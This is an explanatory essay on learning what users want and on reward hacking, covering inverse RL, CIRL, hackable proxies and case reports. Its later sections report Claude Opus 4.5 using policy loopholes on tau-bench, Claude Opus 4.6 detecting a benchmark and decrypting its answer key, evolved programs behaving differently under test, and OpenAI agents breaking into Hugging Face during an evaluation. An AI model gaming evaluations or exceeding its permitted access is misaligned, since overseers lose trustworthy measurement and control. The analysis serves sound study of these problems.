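### Asking over several turns

An assistant often needs to ask more than one question to learn what a user wants. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) models the whole conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process. The state consists of the exact task the user has in mind, how much of it the user has worked out or revealed so far, and the conversation. The assistant sees only the conversation. At each turn it sends a message and either continues talking or commits to carrying out a task.

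Dai and colleagues turn ordinary benchmarks into conversations of this kind. A language model that knows the full task plays the user. It starts with something as vague as "I need something to keep him busy" and becomes more specific as the assistant responds. After each turn, the assistant ranks 15 candidate tasks, one of which is correct. It does this in a separate thread to keep the list out of the conversation. The assistant's reward is 1.5r − 0.02T, where T is the number of turns and r ranges from 1 when the correct task is ranked first to 0 when it is ranked last.

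One place in the ranking is therefore worth 1.5/14, or about 0.11, while each turn reduces the reward by 0.02. Another question is worth asking if it moves the correct task up by at least a fifth of a place on average, so the penalty for asking is much lower here than in Nora's inbox. An assistant that ranks the correct task second still receives 93% of the credit for ranking, even though it would carry out the wrong task. If it ranked "delete" first and "archive" second, Nora would lose her newsletters. Dai and colleagues also report how often the correct task came first, which avoids this problem. On average, the 14 models they tested ranked it first between 22% and 32% of the time, depending on the kind of task.

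A household robot faces the same choice between asking and acting. In *PACT* (2026), the robot makes this choice twice, first about the person's general intent and then, given the answer, about the concrete task. Nora's agent would settle whether she wants a tidier inbox or less mail in future before asking which newsletters count as old. The order matters because the general intent affects which detailed questions are worth asking.

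### Why behaviour does not fix the reward

An agent could watch the user instead of asking questions. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function that would explain a person's behaviour, usually assuming that the person acts optimally or nearly so. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, published by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000, characterises all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. There are always many, and Leike and colleagues point out that they always include a reward of zero for everything, under which any behaviour is optimal.

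Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, does not change which action is best. Ambiguity causes trouble when different rewards fit everything observed so far but favour different actions next. Suppose Nora has archived every newsletter unread for three years. She may want a tidy inbox or a searchable record of her trade, and either would explain this. The two explanations predict different choices when her mail account is full and she must either delete something or buy more storage. Leike and colleagues cite a proof that an observer could eventually learn what a fully rational person wants by putting them in enough such situations.

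People are not fully rational, so their behaviour reflects their biases as well as what they want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide the explanation of a person's behaviour into two parts. The reward function R describes what she wants, and the *planner* p, which includes both her good sense and her biases, turns a reward function into a policy. A pair (p, R) explains a policy π if p(R) = π. Even if an observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation, it cannot tell which pair is right.

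| Planner | Reward | What this would mean for Nora |
|---|---|---|
| Produces her actual behaviour whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and archives regardless |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does and never makes a mistake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does and always chooses the worst option |
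| Sensible on the whole, but puts off tedious jobs | Positive for reading the newsletters | She means to read them and never gets round to it |

Only the last row sounds like a person. Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation of their data, a principle known as Occam's razor, but here that preference favours the first three rows. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that explains Nora's behaviour can generate it in one short step, by applying the planner to the reward, so no such pair can be much simpler than a bare description of what she does. The first three rows need only that description plus a few lines of code, which puts them among the simplest explanations possible.

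A second result is that simplicity can't even settle the sign of the reward, and so whether Nora wants to read her newsletters or dreads it. If the reward in any sensible pair is reversed, and the planner is reversed so that it does badly whatever it used to do well, Nora's behaviour comes out unchanged and the program is longer by little more than two minus signs. The possible damage is large. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to note that, for any policy the helper adopts, there is some reward function under which that policy does at least half as badly as the worst possible choice. Nothing in Nora's behaviour rules that function out.

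What counts as "simple" depends on the programming language, and somebody could design one in which the sensible pair has a very short name. The claim that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones is a conjecture, though the result about signs does not depend on it. The argument for the conjecture is that a full account of Nora's biases would have to specify how strong each one is and when it applies, and people from different cultures, or even the same person on different days, disagree about what counts as a bias.

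### Three replies

One reply is to assume something about human error. Many methods treat people as noisily rational, meaning that they are more likely to choose an option the more it is worth to them. This assumption excludes the reversed reward. It works well for random slips but badly for systematic ones. If Nora puts off her reading every evening, a noisily rational model infers that she doesn't want to read. Other researchers have modelled particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the present, and inferred them together with the preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves propose adding assumptions of this kind, which they call normative assumptions, and hope that a few will be enough for data to settle the rest.

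Another reply is that people can say what they want. Leike and colleagues observe that telling a robot you would like coffee every morning at eight is much easier than making it yourself at that time for several days while the robot watches. Speech carries far more information than silent behaviour, but formally it is still behaviour. Nora's emails fit an honest writer just as well as they fit someone with the opposite wishes who always says the opposite of what she wants. Language helps because we assume that people mostly mean what they say. Few would object to that assumption, but it is exactly the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann have in mind.

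The third reply, that language models already know how people judge one another, is stronger today than in 2017. Leike and colleagues suggested that an agent that had learned concepts such as cooperation and fairness might need much less instruction about what its user wants. A language model can predict that most people would attribute Nora's unread newsletters to lack of time. It has learned the shared assumptions as facts about what people say.

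Somebody still has to decide that the agent should treat those common judgements as a guide to what Nora really wants, since no observation can establish that. But this one short assumption replaces a complete theory of human error, so the impossibility result is much less of a problem for an agent that starts from human language than for one that starts from nothing. The agent is left with ordinary ambiguity between sensible explanations, such as those for why Nora keeps giving in to Hale, and it has to ask which is right.

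### A written reward as evidence

Bayes' rule also applies when the user or designer writes the reward down. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants, given the situations the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice builds a robot to reach a target quickly, preferably along dirt paths and off the grass. She tests it on maps with grass and dirt. When the robot later meets lava, which Alice never considered, it may drive straight in if it takes her reward literally.

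The key assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that work well where they test them. The probability that Alice writes a particular reward is proportional to e^(βv), where v is how well the resulting behaviour on the training maps would satisfy her true wishes, and β is how skilled the robot takes her to be. The robot can then use Bayes' rule to infer a distribution over her true wishes from the reward she wrote. The training maps contain no lava, so a reward that punishes lava and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour there. Her written reward is therefore equally good evidence that she wants lava avoided and that she is indifferent to it, and the robot should remain uncertain about lava even if her formula happens to assign it a number.

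The robot then needs a rule for acting on its uncertainty. Suppose each step subtracts 1 from the score, the straight route takes six steps and crosses one square of unknown ground, and a detour takes ten. The robot assigns equal probability to the unknown square being worth −10 or +10. On average the straight route scores −6 and the detour −10, so a robot that maximises its average score takes the straight route. In the worst case the straight route scores −16. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have their robot plan for the worst case, so it would take the detour.

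In simulations, the cautious robot largely avoided lava that the literal robot drove into. It also coped with a simple form of reward hacking. Two sensors agreed about the ground on the training maps but disagreed about some squares on the test maps, and the cautious robot headed for a target on which both agreed. The method did less well when a program first sorted the ground into the types Alice knew, because the program could label lava as a target. The experiments used only simulated designers and rewards that were simple weighted sums, and the method can only recover wishes that are among its candidates.

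Linguists describe listeners as reasoning in a similar way. If somebody tells you some of the apples are red, you conclude that not all are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. The 0.2 for "unsubscribe" in Nora's case came from the same reasoning. Inverse reward design adds that her instruction is weak evidence about messages she wasn't thinking of. If one of the old newsletters contains the only copy of a ticket she has paid for, the agent should not conclude from "clear out the old newsletters" that she wants that message deleted.

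Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that caution has a drawback, because a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar avoids "a giant pot of gold" as well as lava. In the example above, the unknown square was as likely to be worth +10 as −10, and the robot never finds out which. They expect that the robot would make better use of its uncertainty by asking the designer follow-up questions.

### A game in which the human teaches

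Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching, but a person who knows that a robot is learning from her would do better to teach it. *Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, the 2016 model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, is a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on a number θ that only the human knows, though both know the initial probability of each value. Because they share the reward, the robot has a reason to learn θ and the human has a reason to teach the robot.

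In a small example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. The human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. She goes first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she considered only her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that she strongly prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she instead hides her slight preference by making one of each, she loses 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

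More generally, making one of each is better than making two staples when 1 + 50 exceeds 92(1 − θ), that is, when θ is above 41/92. By symmetry, the upper limit is 51/92. An expert who ignores the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. So a robot does not always learn the most from a perfect demonstration of the task. In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen rewards, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that robots learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from expert ones. The teaching path passed through two areas of high reward, while the expert went straight to the best one and stayed there.

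Leike and colleagues object that this model's solution requires the human to follow a strategy that nobody can prescribe to real users, and that it assumes she can observe her own reward function. If she could, she might simply write it down. They also argue that the model replaces the problem of specifying a reward with the problem of specifying a prior over rewards.

In the newsletter example, suppose the designer never imagined that "clear out" could mean "archive", and gave deleting a prior of 0.75, unsubscribing 0.25 and archiving 0. After the same instruction, the posterior for deleting is 0.9. Deleting is then worth 0.95 and asking 0.80, so the agent deletes everything without asking. Later evidence can't raise the probability of archiving above 0, because Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood by the prior, which is 0.

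Still, an agent can usually recover more easily from a bad prior than from a bad reward. If the designer had given archiving even a small probability, Nora's complaints would raise that probability, whereas an agent with a fixed reward for deleting would keep deleting however much she complained. As Leike and colleagues say, the difficulty is now in specifying the prior, but it is also smaller, provided that the prior leaves out nothing important.

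### A perfect reward for a perfect agent

The models so far describe how an agent can find out what the user wants. Other results take the user's true reward as given and describe what happens when the agent optimises something else. In principle, what the agent optimises need not differ from the true reward. In Leike and colleagues' existence argument, the agent receives reward only while its whole history is as the user intends, so an optimal agent would do nothing wrong.

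Real agents are not optimal. Suppose Nora's agent earns one point a day for a week as long as its history is perfect, and it misfiles a letter on Monday morning. It earns nothing for the rest of the week, whether it apologises and corrects the mistake or deletes her whole account. The reward identifies the best policy but does not distinguish between policies that fail early, and an agent in training is nearly always following one of those. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) point out that the existence argument does not cover how a reward ranks all the policies, and they study that ranking.

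### When a proxy cannot mislead

Skalse and colleagues call a pair of rewards *hackable* if some change of policy raises the expected total of one and lowers the expected total of the other. If no such change exists, the pair is *unhackable*, and an agent that improves its proxy score never makes things worse for the user. With an unhackable pair, a change of policy can still alter one total while leaving the other the same.

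One example is a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms. Each reward function assigns a value to each room, and the robot's total reward is the sum of the values of the rooms it cleans.

| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy value | Can the proxy mislead? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: it prefers the attic alone (true value 1) to bedroom and kitchen (2) |
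| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: it prefers attic and bedroom (2.5) to the kitchen alone (3) |

Leaving out one room is safe here, but not two. A proxy can safely omit moderate differences in value but not large ones, and the designer can't tell which she has omitted unless she knows the true values.

The safe cases depend on the robot either always cleaning a room or never cleaning it. If the robot in the first row can instead act at random, the proxy can rank a worse policy above a better one. A policy that always cleans only the attic has a proxy score of 1 and a true value of 1. A policy that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine days out of ten, has a lower average proxy score of 0.9 but a higher average true value of 1.9.

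Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens if the agent may use any policy, including random ones, and neither reward gives all policies the same value. Under those conditions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. This is because expected reward depends linearly on how often the agent takes each action in each state. Random policies fill in the space between the fixed ones, and two different linear rankings of a filled-in space must put some pair of policies in opposite orders. The result still holds if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only those that are nearly free of randomness. If the agent has only a finite list of policies, as in the table, there is always some unhackable proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward, except in the trivial case where all the policies behave alike.

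The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Skalse and colleagues admit that its definition is also very demanding. A proxy counts as hackable if it undervalues an excellent policy that no training process would ever find, such as one that has a dishwashing robot solve climate change. In the example with random cleaning, an agent that maximises the proxy ends up cleaning the attic and the bedroom every day. At worst it neglects the kitchen, which most owners could tolerate. Skalse and colleagues sensibly advise treating learned rewards as a way to train a policy, and checking the policy itself before using it. But their statement that such rewards "cannot be safely optimized" goes further than the theorem, which shows that a bad step exists, not that training will take it.

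*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, gives a more forgiving definition of reward hacking. An agent optimised for a proxy is hacking if it achieves less true reward than a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward correlate. By this standard, a cleaning robot that dumps its dirt and collects it again is hacking, because an ordinary cleaner would leave less dirt on the floor. Skipping the kitchen does not count as hacking if the ordinary cleaner would have done only one room. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues and uses it to prove that the repaired rewards are not hackable. The definition matches what most people would call hacking, but applying it requires knowing the true reward.

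### When the proxy leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study how much harm an incomplete proxy can do when an agent's reward includes only some of the attributes of the world that a user cares about. More of any attribute is always better for the user, but all of them draw on limited resources. In their example, a company that recommends content cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100, which represents the audience's limited attention. The company rewards only the first two because it finds the last two hard to measure.

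Suppose the system starts with high values for diversity and well-being, chosen for illustration, and that no attribute can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy and the true value rise together, so the company has good reason to trust its measure. After the midpoint, the proxy gains another 4.1 while the true value falls by 5.9, ending below where it began. Experiments with learned reward models have since produced curves of this shape.

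Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two general results. The first is that if optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value, though that value may be tolerable. The second, stronger result assumes that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad for the user, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. Under these conditions, optimising any fixed incomplete proxy eventually pushes the user's utility below any given level. This typically happens when returns diminish. For example, the tenth hour spent on one client's letter adds much less value than the first, while the neglected clients grow angrier.

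The theorem requires that the agent keeps optimising and that there is a shared budget, so that more of one thing means less of another. Nora's agent can file newsletters without taking anything from her clients, so optimising a proxy that covers only filing will do no harm of this kind. But satisfying senders can conflict with her confidentiality, because the fastest way to satisfy them is to give them what they ask for, and there is no limit to how bad a breach can be.

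Two remedies follow from the model. The agent could leave unchanged every attribute the proxy omits, which would make any gain on a suitably chosen proxy a real gain, but it would have to know which attributes those are. The user could also monitor the world and revise the proxy as things change. If the agent may waste resources without limit, the only safe policy is to switch it off immediately. If it wastes nothing and moves slowly compared with the user's checks, she can guarantee improvement by rewarding, at each stage, the attributes that currently matter most to her.

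In the table, revenue and engagement are the right choice at the start, because each is low and an extra unit uses up little of the budget. At the midpoint all four matter equally, and the company should stop. To do that, it has to notice that well-being has fallen to 5, but it chose its proxy because it had trouble measuring well-being. The user still has to see what has happened, although revising the proxy means she doesn't have to write down everything she wants in advance.

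A proxy can also fail because it includes too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a reward that gives a little credit for reaching a useful intermediate stage. Suppose an agent earns 1,000 points for reaching the goal but must then wait 10,000 steps before trying again, so it averages about 0.1 points per step. If the proxy also gives 50 points, a twentieth of the goal's reward, for every step spent at the intermediate stage, the agent will stay there forever. The paper's theorem covers only one specially built environment, but designers often give partial credit to speed up learning. An email agent that earned a little for every polished draft could keep polishing and never send anything.

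### Separating a creative solution from a degenerate one

On this argument, only the user's intention can separate AlphaGo's Move 37 from the racing boat's circling. The score can't separate them, because both scored well. Surprise, measured as the distance between a solution and what people normally do, can't either, because both solutions were unlike anything people normally do. A filter that rejected surprising solutions would have rejected Move 37.

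No rule based only on score and surprise can always distinguish a degenerate solution from a brilliant one. Suppose two people own the same racing game. One wants a program that wins races, and the other wants to set a points record. In both homes, the boat circles for the same number of points, and none of the players has tried this before. The solution is degenerate for the first owner and brilliant for the second, although the score and the surprise are identical. Similarly, Move 37 would be a failure for a teacher who had ordered a program that plays like a typical club member.

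Nobody had to study the intentions of AlphaGo's designers to see that a high score in Go was good, but only because the designers had chosen a score that matched what they wanted. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues shows how rarely this happens when the agent is free to choose any policy, because the score must rank policies exactly as the designers would.

A more practical objection is that score and surprise can still be useful evidence. If an agent finishes a day's correspondence in one second, something is probably wrong. Suppose that of every 100 solutions that are both very surprising and very high-scoring, 90 exploit a flaw. A filter that rejects all 100 would be right 90% of the time, but it would also discard the ten good ideas that were the reason for not simply copying people, much as the robot that avoided lava also avoided gold. The argument therefore allows score and surprise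 to be used to flag suspicious solutions, but not to make the final decision about which to reject.

How a solution works is better evidence of a flaw than its score is, because most kinds of tampering go against what most people intend. But to call something a flaw, one still has to know how somebody meant the system to work. Leike and colleagues mention that Super Mario World lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory give itself a higher score. Most designers would call this cheating, but the organiser of a contest in exploiting old games would welcome it.

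So the argument holds if "separate" means getting every case right. Its conclusion is partly true by definition, since a degenerate solution is one that the person who set the task would reject. The case of the two owners also shows that nothing measurable in the score or in ordinary behaviour can replace that person's verdict. Formal definitions of reward hacking depend on that verdict too, because each compares the proxy with the true reward.

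An agent can distinguish between two solutions without a complete account of what the user wants. An agent steering a boat might be 90% sure its owner wants to win races and 10% sure he wants points. It can recognise that the two goals require different choices about circling but mostly the same steering, so it only needs to ask whether he wants a boat that circles for points and never finishes. The wording matters because an owner who wants to win races will probably say yes if the agent asks only whether it may use a new route that scores higher.

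## Case reports of unexpected solutions

If only the person who set a task can decide whether a surprising solution is brilliant or degenerate, then judging a real case requires knowing what the score measured, what someone had asked for, whose intention counted, and whether that person would still approve after seeing how the agent got its result. The older cases are easy to judge, but in two cases from November 2025 and March 2026, people who agreed on the facts reached different verdicts.

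### A move, a boat and two evolved programs

On 10 March 2016, in Seoul, AlphaGo played the second of five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. On move 37, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, a kind of move that players had long thought gave the opponent too much territory. Commentators wondered whether it was a mistake. AlphaGo had learned to predict human moves before it improved by playing against itself, and it estimated the chance of a human choosing this one at about 1 in 10,000, as Cade Metz reported in *In Two Moves, AlphaGo and Lee Sedol Redefined the Future* (2016). Leike and colleagues credit the move with turning the game in AlphaGo's favour. AlphaGo won the game and later the match, four games to one.

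DeepMind wanted a program that wins at Go, and training rewarded AlphaGo for winning. DeepMind's researchers could study AlphaGo's unexpected move afterwards and find only good play. Training gave no extra credit for a larger margin, so AlphaGo would win by as little as half a point, but the rules of Go give no extra credit for a larger margin either.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, collects stories from researchers who evolve programs. To evolve a program, a computer makes many random variants of it, keeps those that score best and varies them again. In one story, a university class held a tournament of five-in-a-row on a board without edges. When a move fell outside the area in play, the students' programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include it. One evolved program made moves so far away that its opponents ran out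 of memory and crashed, which lost them the game. In a table of results, these wins would look the same as AlphaGo's. But the class wanted to compare players of five-in-a-row, and a program that wins by crashing its opponents may hardly be able to play.

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described the boat race in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). The game, CoastRunners, gives points for hitting targets along the course but none directly for finishing it. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Their agent found a lagoon with three targets that kept reappearing, and circled there to knock them over repeatedly. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% more than human players. Leike and colleagues cite the case as an example of exploiting a bug, but the game seems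 to have worked as its makers intended, and the mistake was to use its score as a reward for racing.

Lehman and colleagues also describe programs that evolved to behave differently under test. Charles Ofria was studying small self-copying programs to see how a population would evolve if no mutation could make its members copy faster. His system therefore ran each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds levelled off for a while and then rose again. The test environment supplied different inputs from the main one, and some mutants had evolved to stop copying when they received the test inputs. After Ofria made the inputs alike, new mutants appeared that used their faster methods only at random, so some passed the test by luck.

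Ofria wanted slow copying everywhere but measured it only in the test, so he would have rejected these programs as soon as he saw how they passed. The programs had no awareness of the test or intent to deceive him. They survived because they copied slowly in the test, while his system deleted those that copied fast in both environments.

### A ticket that nobody could change

Each of these programs had one person or team to satisfy. A customer-service agent has to help a customer while following a company's rules, and the company and the customer may want different things. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025), developed at Sierra, a company that makes such agents, tests this situation. A language model plays the customer from a script that the agent can't see. The agent has the company's policy and tools for reading and changing its bookings. When the conversation ends, a program checks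 whether the bookings database matches the one final state the designers consider correct, and whether the agent gave the customer any required information. The agent scores 1 if both are right and 0 otherwise.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported how its model Claude Opus 4.5 had done on a later version of the test. The simulated airline forbids changes to basic economy bookings, its cheapest kind, and in some tasks the designers expected the agent to refuse such a change. But the policy lets every customer change cabin, and lets customers in higher cabins change flights, so the model upgraded the booking first and then moved the flight. In other runs it cancelled the booking and made a new one, on the grounds that this was not a modification. The scoring program marked these solutions as failures.

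Anthropic gave two rather different accounts of the upgrade. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, the launch announcement, called it "insightful (and legitimate)" and said it had failed only because nobody had anticipated it. The announcement added that clever ways round intended constraints could count as reward hacking in other contexts. The *System Card* (2025), which describes the model's testing, said that the upgrade led to an outcome the policy was meant to prevent, and that the model had followed the letter of its instructions but not their spirit.

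Much of the difference depends on whose intention one considers. The customer wanted to fly on other dates. One simulated customer had lost a family member, and the model wrote "This is heartbreaking" in its reasoning, which led Anthropic to suggest that empathy was behind the behaviour. A customer who knew the price of the upgrade would probably have approved of everything the agent did.

The airline's intention is harder to establish because the airline is fictional. Suppose a basic ticket costs $120 and an economy ticket on the same flight costs $180. The airline seems to lose nothing when one customer upgrades before changing the flight, since that customer has paid the full economy price. But once customers know they can upgrade later, they have no reason to pay for flexibility in advance. Of 100 customers who would have paid the extra $60 at the start, perhaps ten will need to change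 their plans, so the airline would collect $600 instead of $6,000. Anthropic also mentions an optional last step, in which the model moves the customer back to basic economy after the change. If the airline refunds the $60, the customer has changed the flight while paying only the basic fare. An airline might welcome the upgrade for one bereaved passenger, dislike it as a general practice, and object strongly to the downgrade.

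thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, defends the model and says that human agents have done the same thing in exactly these situations. On this view, the agent should obey an instruction to follow the spirit of the rules if it has one. Otherwise the rules are the rules, and an airline that dislikes the result should rewrite them. Courts take a similar line when they interpret an unclear clause against the party that wrote it. But a judge has to be fair to both sides, whereas the airline has put this agent to work on its own behalf. An employee who found the gap might reasonably use it for one customer and would also be expected to mention it to a manager.

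The test's designers also wanted to measure whether agents follow a policy, so they wrote each script so that the policy would allow only one outcome. To find ambiguities, they had an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo attempt the tasks, read the conversations, and revised the scripts until they felt certain that none remained. This method can reveal only the routes that the trial agent takes. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, solved only about 35% of the airline tasks, so it is unsurprising that a much stronger model later found a combination of clauses that the designers had missed. Yao and colleagues warned that an agent might score 1 without having done everything right, for example by skipping the customer's consent. In the upgrade case the error was the opposite, because the agent scored 0 without having broken any written rule.

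The opening example in Yao and colleagues' paper also makes it doubtful that the airline meant to prevent every change of plan. A customer with a basic economy ticket wants a different flight. The agent explains that it can't change the booking but can cancel it and book another, because the booking was made less than 24 hours ago. Yao and colleagues present this as the right response, yet cancelling and rebooking is the other route that Anthropic calls a loophole. The 24-hour limit may explain the difference, since the policy expressly allows cancellation within that time.

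*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) treats the upgrade as a case of ambiguous policy. Under the answer key, a ticket sold as basic economy stays basic economy permanently. The agents that upgraded the ticket assumed that its current class is what matters. The policy does not settle which interpretation is right. OpenAI's GPT-5 also proposed and carried out the upgrade, so the behaviour is not peculiar to Anthropic's model or its training.

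Sierra has since corrected wrong answers and ambiguities in the tasks, with the help of an audit by Amazon and several fixes from Anthropic. The revised test, *𝜏³-Bench*, came out on 18 March 2026, according to Barres, one of its developers. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) describes a task in the revised test in which an agent appears to succeed by upgrading a basic economy ticket and then moving the customer to a cheaper nonstop flight. The customer saves more on the flight than the upgrade costs, so the airline ends up with less money than before. If the agent does succeed, the new answer key passes a route that the old one failed.

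Anthropic was not alone in finding the airline tasks unreliable. A Princeton page on the first version of the test, *Benchmark*, warns that 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults in their grading or wording. Anthropic's part in correcting the test may still look suspicious, because its own model had failed it and benefited from the correction. Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% on the original airline tasks, against 70% for Anthropic's smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a version that Anthropic had corrected, the scores were 87.8% and 77.4%. That version fixed other faults too, so the loopholes account for only part of the change. Anthropic also advised against using the airline section to compare models, and left it out when reporting on its next model in February 2026.

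Anthropic's most useful finding was that the model stopped using the loopholes once the policy's wording made explicit that its purpose was to prevent any route to a modification. The model may have misjudged what the airline wanted, or it may have judged correctly but put the customer's wishes first where the policy left room. Better inference would help in the first case, but in the second the agent needs a rule about whose wishes come first. When thezvi put the dilemma to several models, Opus 4.5 found it a hard decision and leaned towards helping the customer, while Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 sided with the airline. This slightly favours the second explanation, although a model's opinion about a case is weak evidence of how it would act in one.

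When a policy's purpose is unstated, upgrading the customer at full price seems defensible. The customer pays the price of a flexible ticket, and the airline's rules allow each step. Downgrading the customer afterwards is much harder to defend, because it only serves to recover the money that made the upgrade fair. The scoring program could not distinguish the two approaches, because both left the database different from the answer key.

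### The answer key on the web

BrowseComp is a test of web research with 1,266 questions whose answers are on the internet but hard to find. Anthropic gave it to Claude Opus 4.6, with several copies of the model working together. On two questions the model worked out that it was taking a test, identified which one, and obtained the protected answer key, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*. It had first searched honestly, in one case using around 30 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in a dozen languages before it began to suspect that such an oddly specific question came from an exam. It confirmed one of the answers with an ordinary search and submitted the other directly from the key.

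Anthropic found 16 more questions on which the model had tried the same thing but failed for technical reasons. In four cases the model looked for the test instead of doing the research, and it never gave a usable answer.

Anthropic does not regard this as an alignment failure, because nobody had restricted how the model could search. It does see a warning about how far a model may go to complete a task, especially a long and difficult one, and it wants researchers to treat protecting tests as a continuing contest with the models that take them. The Decoder is more critical, saying that the model gamed the test instead of doing the intended task. An automatically written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), says that the behaviour undermines the integrity of evaluations.

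The score measured whether the model's final answer was correct. But Anthropic already had the answer and asked the question to learn how well the model does research, which an answer copied from the key didn't show. A historian who asked the same question for a book might be happy with a correct answer from any source, provided she could check it.

By the 2018 definition of alignment, this was a failure, though it did little harm. Anthropic's defence works if alignment means obeying the restrictions one has been given, but the 2018 definition also covers a user's unstated intentions. The model had good evidence of one, because it had concluded that it was taking a test, and people who protect an answer key do not want candidates to read it. It had also thought of an honest alternative, having considered that the question might be unanswerable and that the test might be whether an AI would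 admit defeat.

In March 2026 Anthropic updated its *System Card* (2026) for the model after running what it calls an improved "cheating detection" process. The process flagged 11 "unintended solutions" among the answers from the cooperating copies. Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those questions. The model still got eight right, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. For a single copy of the model, the process flagged three further answers, which Anthropic simply marked wrong. Readers can tell only from this check that the shortcut barely affected the published result and that the model often did not need it.

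A far more serious incident followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. The independent evaluator METR concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

### When a computer can check the answer

In mathematics, people can often check a result without knowing how anyone found it. The Jacobian conjecture, first posed in 1939, is about polynomial maps, which use polynomial formulas to send each point to another point. One such map sends each point (x, y) in the plane to (x + y², y), and another polynomial map undoes it by sending (x, y) to (x − y², y). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks the space around each point, and for the first map it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that whenever the determinant is the same non-zero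 number everywhere, some polynomial map undoes the original.

A counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable showed that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. Anyone given the map's formulas and the right two points can calculate the determinant and check that the map sends both points to the same place, which means that no other map can undo it.

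This result is as surprising as Move 37 but easier to judge, because the counterexample can be checked without waiting for the end of the game or finding out what the customer was told. If the model had found it by disreputable means, people might object to those means, but the conjecture would still be false.

Even in mathematics, people disagree about what they want from AI. In September 2026, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark, because solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

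Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua had given mathematics as the exceptional case in which the proxy and the intention can coincide. This holds for a person who wants a proof of one precise statement, but the medallists are discussing why mathematicians care about such statements. Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of understanding because it required people to develop new ideas and explain them to others. An agent that reaches the answer some other way weakens that connection, much as an agent that circles in a lagoon breaks the connection between points and racing. The mathematicians, however, still receive something they asked for. A counterexample stops people from trying to prove a false statement, and they can study it afterwards, as Tao did. But a proof checker can't measure whether anyone has understood the result, so a reward for understanding would again depend on human judgement.

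### What one case can establish

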